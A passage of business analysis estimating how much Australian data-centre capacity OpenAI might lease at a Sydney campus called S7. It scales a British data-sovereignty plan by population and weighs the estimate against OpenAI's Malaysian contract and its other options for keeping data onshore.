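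The main argument for extra capacity in Sydney is that some data has to stay in Australia. The British plan is a rough guide to how much computing that might require, because OpenAI intended it for similar work, such as public services, regulated industries and national security. Australia has about 40% of Britain's population, so if its needs were proportional, the British range of 17MW to 67MW would become about 7MW to 27MW, or 1% to 5% of S7.

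This estimate is crude, and demand for AI has grown quickly since September 2025. But even five times the higher figure would fill only a quarter of the campus. To fill the rest, OpenAI would need to bring in general or overseas work, which could go to the Malaysian sites instead.

The Malaysian contract therefore probably makes a large OpenAI lease at S7 less likely, though a small one is still possible. OpenAI also has other ways to keep data onshore. In South Korea, it is talking to several local operators about processing requests inside the country while the larger project is pending. It could do the same in Australia with Microsoft or Firmus, which both have sites there.
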